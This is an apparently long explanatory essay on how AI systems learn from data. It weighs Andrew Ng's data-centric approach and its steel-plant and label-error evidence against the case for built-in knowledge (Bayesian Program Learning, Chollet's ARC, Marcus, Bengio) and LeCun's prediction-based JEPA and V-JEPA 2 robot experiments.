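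At Google and Baidu, Ng had many millions of examples. He told an interviewer in Strickland's *Andrew Ng* (2022) that he once built a face recognition system with 350 million images. His later customers at Landing AI were factories, which might have 50 pictures of a particular defect, and each needed a different system. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying that nobody could carry out tens of thousands of AI projects worth $1 million to $5 million each, because he couldn't hire 10,000 engineers to build 10,000 systems. Factory staff can't be expected to invent network designs, but they know what a defect looks like and can label pictures of it.

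In the same interview, Ng told Strickland that enlarging networks and datasets could still bring progress, and that he was excited about even larger language models. But he thought this approach suited only certain problems. For many others, he argued, good network designs were freely available, and better data would bring faster gains.

Much of the method consists of making labels consistent. Ng (2021), in *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, gave the example of a factory that inspects pills for scratches. When the team plots the inspectors' decisions about which pills are defective against scratch length, there is no clear pattern. The solution is to sort the pictures by scratch length and agree on a limit, say 2.5 millimetres, above which a pill is defective. Without that rule, similar inputs lead to different answers, as they do when New York and Detroit house prices are mixed.

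Ng offered a theoretical reason why clean labels matter so much for small datasets. When a fixed rule determines the labels and the network can represent that rule, learning theory suggests that error on new examples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. When the labels are noisy, the part of the error that more data can remove may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*m*. Cutting that error to a tenth would take 10 times as many examples if the labels are clean, but 100 times as many if they are noisy. These results describe idealised learners, and Ng said only that they hold in some cases, so they explain the value of clean labels better than they predict the error at a particular factory.

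Most of his other advice is about finding inconsistencies. Two people label the same sample of pictures, and the team looks at where they disagree. Ng prefers to have the labellers agree on a rule and write it into the instructions, with pictures of borderline cases, rather than add more labellers and take a majority vote, as many projects would. He found that almost any rule is better than none. If pictures are too blurred or too low in contrast for a person to judge, he would throw them out or refocus the camera.

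Ng said that a company with 100 million pictures can tolerate noisy labels because the errors average out, but a company with 50 or 100 can't. In Strickland's interview, he said that finding and correcting inconsistent labels is a more efficient way to build a good system than collecting enough data to outweigh them. He still wanted more data where error analysis showed a need for it. When he found that a speech system did badly with background car noise, he collected more speech with car noise, because collecting more of everything would have been slow and expensive.

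### The steel plant

Ng's best-known evidence comes from a steel manufacturer that wanted software to spot 39 types of defect in pictures of steel sheets. The plant wanted 90% accuracy. Its existing system had 76.2%, according to *Data-Centric AI*, a page by Ultralytics, which sells image recognition software. Ng said that several teams spent months changing the network without any improvement. One of his engineers then worked on the data for about two weeks and raised the accuracy above 90%. 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021), a short summary of the project, reports no gain from work on the model and a gain of 16.9 points from work on the data, which would make the final accuracy 93.1%.

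Ng gave the example of a defect called "foreign particle", specks of lubricant on the steel. Only about 30 of roughly 10,000 pictures showed it. Two people had drawn boxes around the specks in different but reasonable ways, and nobody had noticed for months. The engineer spotted the difference and asked one of them to change their method, which solved the problem in two days.

All these figures come from Ng's own company, Landing AI, which sells the software the engineer used. Its *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* reports a similar result, that accuracy at detecting critical defects rose from between 70% and 80% to 93%, and that the team spent less than a tenth of its time on the model. But the company's account doesn't include the number of test pictures, the changes the earlier teams tried, or how much each correction to the data contributed.

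The 30 pictures can't explain much of the gain. If accuracy means the share of pictures the system gets right, they make up only about 0.3% of the total. If it is an average over the 39 types of defect, a single type can add at most 2.6 points. Most of the 16.9 points must have come from other corrections, which may well have been similar.

Part of the 16.9 points could have come from better measurement if the engineer also corrected the labels on the test pictures. Ng's book sensibly recommends correcting development and test labels together, but a system can then score higher without having improved, because some of its "mistakes" were correct answers marked wrong. The case is still good evidence that inconsistent labels can hold up a project for months, but it is weak evidence about how much a typical project would gain by fixing them.

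### Independent tests

Bad labels are common. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten standard image, text and audio datasets. They used a trained network to flag examples where its prediction cast doubt on the label, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and about half of the flagged examples met that criterion.

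On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about 6% for ImageNet and 10% for a huge set of quick drawings. For CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.54%, close to the margin by which Coates, Lee and Ng's simple K-means system had beaten the previous best result on that dataset in 2011. Experts also checked a sample of the ImageNet pictures that the network hadn't flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests a true figure for ImageNet near 20%. However, more than half of these extra problems were pictures that fitted both the given label and another one, and only about 3% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged in a different category.

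Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 well-known ImageNet models, but the ranking changed drastically when Northcutt and colleagues tested the models only on the pictures with corrected labels. The model that had ranked first on those pictures' original labels fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, one of the simpler models, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. If clearly mislabelled pictures made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake a larger relative, ResNet-50.

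This supports Ng's warning that a company with messy labels can end up choosing the wrong model. It doesn't show that cleaning training data improves a model, since Northcutt and colleagues used existing models and trained none on corrected labels. They also mention earlier work which found that networks trained on noisy labels still perform fairly well. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Cleanlab, whose software they used to find label errors, so they too had some commercial interest in the subject.

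Nieberl, Zeiser and colleagues (2025), three of them at the carmaker BMW, made a more direct comparison in *Enhancing the Performance of Computer Vision Systems in Industry*. They used two public sets of inspection pictures, one of cast metal impellers and one of leather, to train a small network to separate good products from defective ones. They first tried to improve the network by varying settings such as the number of filters and the batch size. Then they kept the best settings and changed the data, always testing on the same pictures.

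| Training data | Accuracy on castings (123 test pictures) | Accuracy on leather (60 test pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, best settings | 83% | 53% |
| 39 pictures with doubtful labels removed | 86% | not tried |
| Flipped and resized copies added | 89% | 27% |
| Synthetic pictures added | 93% | 62% |

On castings, the number of defective parts the system passed as good fell from 20 to 7, a drop that a factory would notice. But only three of the ten points gained came from dealing with bad labels, and the rest came from adding pictures. The improvement is still data-centric in Ng's sense, but it is partly due to having more data.

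The leather result is much weaker. The test set had 32 good pieces and 28 defective ones, and the original system classified every piece as good, so it scored 53%. Adding altered copies of the training pictures made it worse than guessing. The final system scored 62%, which is about five more correct answers out of 60 than the original. Nieberl and colleagues warn that their synthetic pictures may have leaked information and inflated the gains. To improve the model, they only adjusted the settings of one small network, when an engineer would normally also try a better one.

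An earlier study of crankshaft defects compared changes to the data with a change to how the system processes pictures. The score, which started at 64.7%, was the overlap between the area the system marked as defective and the true defective area, divided by the total area the two cover. A filter that picks out edges improved the score by 8.4%, and enlarging the training set with altered copies brought it to 86.3%. This result is more in Ng's favour, though the larger gain again came from more pictures, not cleaner labels.

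### Two objections

When Ng started to promote data-centric AI, many practitioners told him that they had been doing it for 20 years. In Strickland's interview, he agreed that a few experts had been doing it by intuition, but said it should become a systematic discipline with proper tools, as had happened with deep learning. Several chapters of his 2018 draft already covered error analysis and label correction. His main addition in 2021 was a claim about priorities, that for many applications the network is already good enough.

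Others accept Ng's methods but see no reason to choose between improving the data and improving the model. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka asked why we can't have both, noting that researchers need to change one thing at a time to tell what helped, while a company that wants the best system can change everything at once. An MIT course gives the same advice in *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, which suggests training a first model and then using it to find problems in the data. Ng's advice to keep the code fixed is best understood as a correction for teams that never look at their data.

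The more serious objection concerns Ng's claim that 50 good pictures can be enough. Strickland asked him whether he meant a network trained on those 50 alone or one already trained on a very large collection. Ng said Landing AI often starts with the second kind, a pretrained network. He called the pretraining "a small piece of the puzzle" and said that choosing the right pictures and labelling them consistently was a bigger one.

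He gave no experiment to support that ranking, and the evidence from inspection suggests that pretraining matters a great deal. Nieberl and colleagues' small network couldn't separate good leather from bad after training on 247 pictures, partly because it had too few defective examples. For the casting pictures, they cite a study that retrained only the last 14 layers of large networks pretrained on other images. It reached 99.72%, well above the 93% they got by improving the data for their small network, though the comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different test pictures.

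If the network was pretrained, Ng's method for small datasets depends on a large dataset that someone else collected. A factory can manage with 50 pictures because the network has already learned about edges, textures and shapes from an enormous number of others. The method is still useful to the factory, but its success isn't evidence that a network can learn from 50 pictures the way a new inspector might, although the inspector also has a lifetime of visual experience.

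### Data work on language models

In a December 2025 letter to his readers, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Ng wrote that improving what large language models know is a more "piecemeal" process than most people realise.

Language models first became general by training on the public web, which covers a huge range of subjects. Progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open text there. To make a model good at a particular programming language, or at discussing a niche in medicine or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a large amount of text on the subject. They then remove low-quality passages and duplicates, and paraphrase some of the rest. For skills such as using a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments and use reinforcement learning to train the model on a narrow set of tasks in them, which Ng regards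 as even more laborious. He calls the whole approach data-centric because so much depends on people's decisions about which text and tasks to train the model on.

The letter is also one of his clearest statements of his critics' argument. He writes that a typical person has read vastly less text than one of these models and had far less practice in simulated environments, yet can generalise to a much wider range of tasks. He suggests that people may learn continuously from feedback, or represent images and other non-text information better than models do. He thinks the way language models break up images still looks like "a hack". He also mentions mechanisms that nobody understands yet.

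Ng accepts that future breakthroughs might make progress less piecemeal, but he expects rapid improvement even without them, from continued work on data and the limited generalisation that models already manage. He thinks this will take many more years of hard work. He rejects both the claim that language models will lead to AGI within a few years and the claim that they are only good for demonstrations.

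## The case for built-in knowledge and learning from few examples

In his December 2025 letter, Ng raised the puzzle of why people learn so much from so little. Many cognitive scientists would answer that people bring prior knowledge to a new task. They already know roughly how objects move, what other people tend to want, and how familiar parts can make up unfamiliar things. A network that starts with almost none of this knowledge has to make up for it with data. On this view, researchers should work on what a network starts with.

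### What people already know

Lake, Ullman and colleagues made the best-known case for built-in knowledge and learning from few examples in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They are cognitive scientists who wanted to build on deep learning, not replace it. They distinguish recognising patterns from building models. A system that recognises patterns learns which features go with which label, or which action earns a high score. One that builds models works out the causes of what it observes, and can then use the model to explain its observations, imagine changes and plan. They think people learn mainly by building models, and they list five main ingredients that make this possible.

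Intuitive physics is a basic sense of how objects behave. By about two months, babies expect objects to hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. Lake and colleagues compare this sense to the physics engine in a video game, which can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall and what happens if someone bumps the table or glues two blocks together. They contrast this with a Facebook network that judged from pictures whether towers would fall. The network did as well as people on photographs of real towers, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to answer that one question, and only for towers of two to four cubes.

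Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Someone watching an expert play a video game sees the expert avoid the birds and infers that birds are dangerous without having to lose a life.

The other three ingredients concern learning itself. Compositionality means building new concepts out of familiar parts, as when a person sees an odd new vehicle as two wheels, a platform and a post with handlebars. Causality means knowing how something comes about, not only which features tend to occur together. Learning to learn means using earlier tasks to speed up later ones. Lake and colleagues claim that people have the ingredients and that the neural networks of the time mostly didn't, but they take no position on which are innate and which a child learns early.

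Their most striking example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, using only the screen and the score. After 924 hours of Frostbite, or about 38 days, it reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. A later version reached 83%, but it scored below 3.5% after its first two hours of play, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the researchers making this case watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and passed the professional's average score within 20 minutes of practice. Their sessions were informal and they knew what they hoped to show, but the gap between their learning speed and the network's is too large for that to matter much.

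People can also switch to a new goal immediately. Someone who knows Frostbite can try for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. The network would need retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human players had years of experience with other games and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They argued that people never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person needs a comparable starting point, wherever it comes from.

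### Learning a character from one example

Three researchers had already built a system on these lines for handwriting. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, recording both the finished images and the movements of the pen. They called the collection Omniglot. Their system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats each character as a short program for drawing it. BPL can make up a new character in four steps:

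1. It picks a number of strokes, and a number of small pen movements in each stroke. Numbers that are common in the alphabets it has studied are more likely.
2. It builds each stroke from a library of such movements, and each choice depends on the movement before it.
3. It sets the size and exact shape of each movement.
4. It decides where each stroke begins, which can be at an independent position or at the start, at the end or partway along an earlier stroke.

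Running the program produces one drawing of the character. BPL adds a little wobble to the strokes, shifts their starting points slightly, tilts or stretches the whole and lays the ink on a grid of pixels. Every one of these choices has a probability, so BPL can calculate how likely it is that a given program produced a given image:

P(program) × P(drawing, given the program) × P(image, given the drawing)

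BPL learned the probabilities from images and pen recordings of 964 characters in 30 alphabets. The researchers then tested it on characters from other alphabets, giving it only the images.

To learn a new character from a single image, BPL generates many possible programs for drawing it with a pen, improves the most promising ones and keeps a handful of the best. It then scores a second image by how probable it would be if the same programs had produced it. Suppose the first image shows a vertical line with a hook that starts halfway down. A second drawing with a longer hook and a slight tilt may have very different pixels, but ordinary variation in handwriting explains the difference. If the hook starts at the bottom instead, the same program could have produced the drawing only through very unlikely variation, so BPL gives it a low score.

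In the main test, people and models saw one image of a new character and had to pick the matching one from 20 characters in the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and BPL 3.3%, compared with 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network of the day and 8.0% for a network designed for this kind of task. Lake and colleagues also tested BPL with some of its ingredients removed. Its error rose to 14.0% when it could use only one stroke per character, and so couldn't combine parts, and to 11.0% without part of what it had learned from earlier alphabets.

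BPL could also draw new versions of a character. Judges who saw nine drawn by people beside nine drawn by BPL picked out the machine's set only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They picked it out 59% of the time when they watched films of the characters being drawn, and 49% of the time when people and BPL invented new characters in the style of a foreign alphabet.

These results are strong evidence that a machine can learn a certain kind of concept from one example about as well as people do. They are weaker evidence that BPL learns better than people, because the volunteers answered quickly and weren't paid extra for correct answers. BPL also doesn't capture some features that people notice, such as parallel lines, symmetry and the optional crossbar of a "7". It was given pen recordings, which the networks weren't, and the knowledge that characters consist of strokes.

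### Neural networks on the same task

Many researchers took up Omniglot, mostly with networks trained directly on one-example learning. The network gets thousands of small made-up tests, each with one example of each of a few characters, and training adjusts its weights until it does well on such tests. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed three years of this work. They found that most groups had switched to an easier test, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets and so looked less alike. These groups had also trained on more alphabets and added rotated copies of characters as new characters. One leading method, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier test. When Lake and colleagues retrained it on the original test, its error rate was 13.7%.

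The table gives errors on the original test, with different amounts of material to learn from beforehand.

| System | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning (2015) | 4.2% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Standard image network (2015) | 23.2% | 13.5% | not tested |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 30.1% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network (2017) | not tested | 7.3% | not tested |
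| Attentive recurrent comparator (2017) | not tested | not tested | 1.5% |

The prototypical network improves greatly with each increase in data, much as speech systems do, while BPL performs nearly as well with 5 alphabets as with 30. Lake and colleagues consider 5 more realistic, because most people can read only one or a few.

The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that looks back and forth between two images, did better than BPL and people. It trained on rotated and distorted copies, which took almost no effort to make, so someone building a product could fairly say that data had solved the problem. Without such copies, BPL still held the record in 2021, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021). The comparator also only compares images, while Omniglot has five tasks, including drawing new examples and dividing a character into strokes. By 2019 no new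 system had attempted all five, and networks that could draw tended to produce versions that varied too much or too little.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras and worked at Google at the time, turned the same intuition into a general theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can "buy" skill at any task either by writing their own knowledge into the program, as the engineers of chess computers did, or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill gained either way is weak evidence of how well the system would cope with something new.

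His extreme example is a program that stores every situation it has met along with the right response, and treats a new situation like the closest stored one. With enough stored situations, this program could play any video game well, although it would have learned almost nothing that carries over to another game. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were closer to this than people realised. OpenAI Five beat top professionals at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but when OpenAI opened it to the public, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days.

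Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. In simplified form, it is the average over the tasks of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task. Chollet measures the other quantities, except skill, as shares of the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share the system already contains before practice. Experience is the share it receives as useful new information while practising, including repeats if it needs the same information many times. Generalisation difficulty is the share that neither the starting system nor the simplest program fitting the practice examples can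 supply.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both started with 0.1 of the solution. If the first needed 0.2 of experience and the second needed 0.9, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equal because their finished skill is the same.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the definition as a guide to building tests, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

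The formula counts prior knowledge against a system only when that knowledge is relevant to the task, so a large model trained on the whole web would still score well if it then learned a truly unfamiliar task from three examples. Chollet also agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal, as it is for most of the products Ng has in mind.

To test for efficiency, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists think infants know about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. In 2019 he found no existing technique that could handle them, though large models have since solved most of the original set.

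His proposed solution is program search, which, like BPL, looks for a program that explains the examples. Researchers would first write a small programming language whose commands express infant-like knowledge, such as "find the objects", "count them" or "extend this line until it hits something". For each puzzle, the system would generate programs in this language that turn every example's first grid into its second, reusing pieces that worked on earlier puzzles. It would then rank the programs by simplicity or plausibility and run the best three on the new grid.

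Program search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 commands, there are 10 billion programs of five steps and 100 billion billion of ten, so the system needs a good way to choose which ones to try. Neural networks are good at making such guesses, and Chollet has been working on combining them with program search. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a laboratory that uses deep learning to guide the search.

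### Marcus on symbols

Gary Marcus, a psychologist formerly at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks need help from symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules like those in algebra or a computer program. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he invents the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can immediately say whether a friend has a schmister, because the rule applies to any person. Deep learning, he wrote, had no way to learn from a definition and needed thousands or millions of examples. Today's chatbots handle invented words like this easily, but his wider argument assumes only that data is never infinite. He concedes that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for anything beyond deep learning. In practice, systems meet cases unlike their training examples, where a rule still holds. *The Next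 Decade in AI* (2020) argues that a robust system needs both rules and networks, because rules over variables don't explain how to learn, which networks do very well. In a July 2025 essay, he claimed that models such as OpenAI's o3 had vindicated him, because they improved when they could write and run ordinary computer code. That is a fair point about what the finished systems contain, although the models learned to write code from enormous amounts of data.

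### Bengio on assumptions that support reasoning

Yoshua Bengio, who had advised Ng to work on algorithms, wants to keep neural networks but change what they assume. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others before seeing any data. Anirudh Goyal and Bengio's *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that a few principles, rather than a long list of tricks, explain human and animal intelligence. It proposes assumptions suited to slow, deliberate reasoning, such as that knowledge should come in separate pieces that the learner can recombine, that each step of reasoning should involve only a few concepts, and that a change in the world should usually have a local cause. Switching off a lamp, for example, changes every pixel in a picture of the room but only one fact about the room. A learner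 that assumes changes are local has to update one piece of its knowledge, while a learner that deals only in pixels may need many new examples. Goyal and Bengio therefore treat assumptions as a way to reduce the data a learner needs, above all when conditions differ from those in training. Bengio's recent work puts safety first. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain observations with explicit theories and state how uncertain it is, without pursuing goals of its own.

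### Does built-in knowledge carry over to large problems?

Critics of these programmes point out that built-in knowledge has worked best in small domains. BPL's designers supplied the idea of pen strokes, the ways strokes can join, and recordings of people drawing, so by Chollet's own reasoning some of its skill came from prior knowledge. Nobody can write a comparable program for how a dog's appearance in a photograph is produced. Baidu's speech system, which did not use phonemes, overtook the traditional systems once it had enough data. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this general pattern "the bitter lesson".

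Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum hoped in 2015 to extend their approach to gestures, tools and spoken words. They mention hearing the name "Kofi Annan" for the first time and then recognising it again. A prototype for Japanese words captured some aspects of how people do this. Warden used about 1,600 recordings per word for the problem of recognising spoken words. Ellis, Albright and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction*, used program search to find rules for how words change form, from small sets of examples in 58 languages. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* compares a program-search system with 389 people on 100 rules for transforming lists. The approach has spread beyond handwriting, but mostly to problems where a short program describes the answer well, and face recognition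 isn't such a problem.

One reply is that some built-in knowledge has worked at a very large scale. Most image networks of the 2010s used convolution, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. As Marcus notes, this builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the image, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined its networks with a hand-coded search through possible moves. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus uses AlphaGo's successors to argue that claims of learning from a blank slate are overstated.

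These assumptions are much more general than knowledge about pen strokes, which probably explains why they lasted. Chollet suggests that people's innate knowledge is general too, because evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. But even general assumptions can become less useful as data grows. Google researchers reported in 2020 that image networks without convolution did worse than networks with it when trained on about a million images, but better when first trained on 300 million.

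The best reply is that nobody has to build the ingredients in by hand. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) describes a system that still draws characters stroke by stroke, but uses neural networks to learn much of what BPL's designers had specified. Its error on the original Omniglot test was modestly higher than BPL's, at 5.7% compared with 3.3%, and it also handled three of the other tasks.

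This reply is a partial concession to supporters of scale, though. If a machine can learn the ingredients, the easiest way to get them may be to train a large network on enough varied experience, as some of them had told Lake and colleagues in 2016. Lake and colleagues sympathised with that hope but weren't sure it was realistic. Training adjusts the weights inside a fixed design, while evolution tried out a vast number of designs over millions of years, and they suspected that some of what people start with can be reached only by changing the design. They offered this as a plausible argument, without experimental support. If a network of fairly ordinary design learned new tasks quickly after enough training, that would count against their suspicion, but it wouldn't show whether the network had acquired something like their five ingredients during training.

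## The case for learning by prediction and from experience

Yann LeCun co-wrote the *Nature* review of deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. He agrees with Lake and colleagues that a machine needs a good grasp of objects, causes and consequences before it can pick up new tasks quickly, but he thinks babies get most of this knowledge by watching, and that machines could too with the right training signal. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, also want a different signal, the reward an agent gets for acting. Neither approach relies much on built-in knowledge, and in that respect both are closer to Ng's early work on unlabelled data than to Bayesian Program Learning.

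### What a child sees

LeCun's position paper *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) addresses three problems: how machines can learn to represent and predict the world by observing it, how networks trained by small adjustments to their weights can reason, and how a system can break an action into steps at several levels and timescales. In his talk *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), he showed a chart of what babies come to understand in their first months, such as that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported ones fall. Babies learn this without anyone labelling it for them. He often adds that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because, he says, the teenager already knows how the world works and only has to learn about the car.

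LeCun thinks text is a poor substitute for such experience, because it describes the world only in part and leaves out what everyone already knows. In recent talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model trains on, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying around 2 million bytes a second, while the model trains on tens of trillions of word fragments of about three bytes each. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a version of this argument that he gave in Paris in July 2026. LeCun accepts that language models are useful and pass exams, but he doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence.

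The comparison is weak because a byte from the eye and a byte of text aren't equivalent. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is already a summary someone chose to write. LeCun counts the repetition as an advantage, since a system can only learn to predict one part of its data from another if the parts are related. A reader's reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, raises the harder problem that blind and deafblind people become intelligent with far less sensory data. A fair count would also include the pictures that today's models train on. Touch and movement still give a deafblind child plenty of direct experience, so the deafblind example weakens the comparison of data more than the idea that experience matters.

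LeCun's proposed remedy is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. 蒋 (2026), in the Chinese feature *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. The feature also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers required a detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning a map of the city. It saw little except directions, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained on the whole web. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complained to the same publication that "world model" has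 come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows how much of the world such a model must cover.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun thinks that training a network to fill in the missing pixels of a partly hidden video, as language models fill in the next word, wastes most of the network's capacity on details it cannot predict. When a glass falls off a table, we can predict that it will break but not where each splinter will land. A language model can give a probability to every word fragment in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that must output a single set of pixels tends to produce a blurred average of the possibilities. Networks that generate one sharp possibility avoid the blur, but they still use capacity on unpredictable details such as the positions of the splinters.

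LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network produces to stand for its input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a version on video at Meta, with LeCun among the researchers. It works like this:

1. The system cuts a short clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and drops some of them.
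2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into encodings.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these encodings and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the encodings of the missing blocks.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip, which gives the encodings that the predictor should have produced.
5. The training procedure adds up the differences between the predicted and the actual encodings of the missing blocks, and adjusts the predictor and the first encoder to reduce them.

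If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) for a missing block and the second encoder gives (0.3, 0.5), the error is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Real encodings are much longer, with 1,408 numbers per block in the largest model. Since the error is calculated from encodings, the encoder can leave out anything that can't be predicted. For a field of grass, it can record that the grass is moving in the wind and ignore the position of each blade.

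This freedom allows a failure called collapse, in which the encoder gives the same numbers to every block of every video. The prediction error would then be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Assran and colleagues prevented collapse by never adjusting the second encoder to reduce the error. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's recent weights, so the targets change slowly and the system can't simply make them all the same.

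That trick works in practice, but without a guarantee. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a replacement, LeJEPA, which penalizes encodings that are not spread evenly in all directions. Identical encodings would then incur a large penalty, so the running average becomes unnecessary.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned from video

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and a million still images. The largest encoder has about a billion weights. To see how much useful information its encodings held, they froze it and trained a small classifier on top, using labelled examples. On a test of recognising which of 174 everyday actions a clip shows, such as pushing something or pretending to push it, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, compared with 69.7% for an earlier model trained partly on text. For cooking videos, V-JEPA 2 predicted five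 actions that might come a second later, and the right one was among them 39.7% of the time. The previous best system, which used a language model several times larger, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's predictions were less accurate for moments further ahead.

The same experiments also support scaling. Increasing the training set from 2 million videos to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, and increasing the network from 300 million weights to a billion raised it by another 1.5. Selecting the videos helped about as much. The largest source had 1.4 million hours of barely filtered YouTube video, and a network trained on selected scenes from it scored 1.4 points higher than one trained on the collection without this selection. Ng would call this data-centric work. The gain may be inflated, though, because the team kept scenes that resembled four smaller datasets,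 three of which are also among the six tests.

The robot experiments are more directly relevant to LeCun's argument. Watching video teaches a system what tends to happen, but not what its own actions will do. The team therefore trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The predictor learned to use the current frame, the arm's position and a movement to predict the encoding of the next frame. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether it succeeded.

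A researcher gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The system tries 800 possible movements in the predictor, compares each predicted outcome with the encoding of the photograph, and picks new candidates close to the best ones. After ten rounds the arm makes the best movement, and the system takes a new camera image and repeats the process. Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded human control. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings, while V-JEPA 2's predictor had trained on about 23,000.

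| Task (10 attempts in each of two laboratories) | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Twenty attempts per task is a small number, but most of the gaps are too wide to be luck. The team also tested Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chipmaker Nvidia that was trained on 20 million hours of video. When the robot planned with Cosmos, it never picked up an object and put it elsewhere, and each movement took four minutes to plan instead of 16 seconds. This fits LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful. But it is only one comparison, run by the inventors of the rival method, and Cosmos is so slow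 that it could evaluate only 80 candidate movements at a time.

People still did some of the planning. For the last two tasks in the table, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination. Without these pictures, the system would have to plan many steps ahead, and small errors in its predictions would build up while the number of possible plans would grow very quickly. The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

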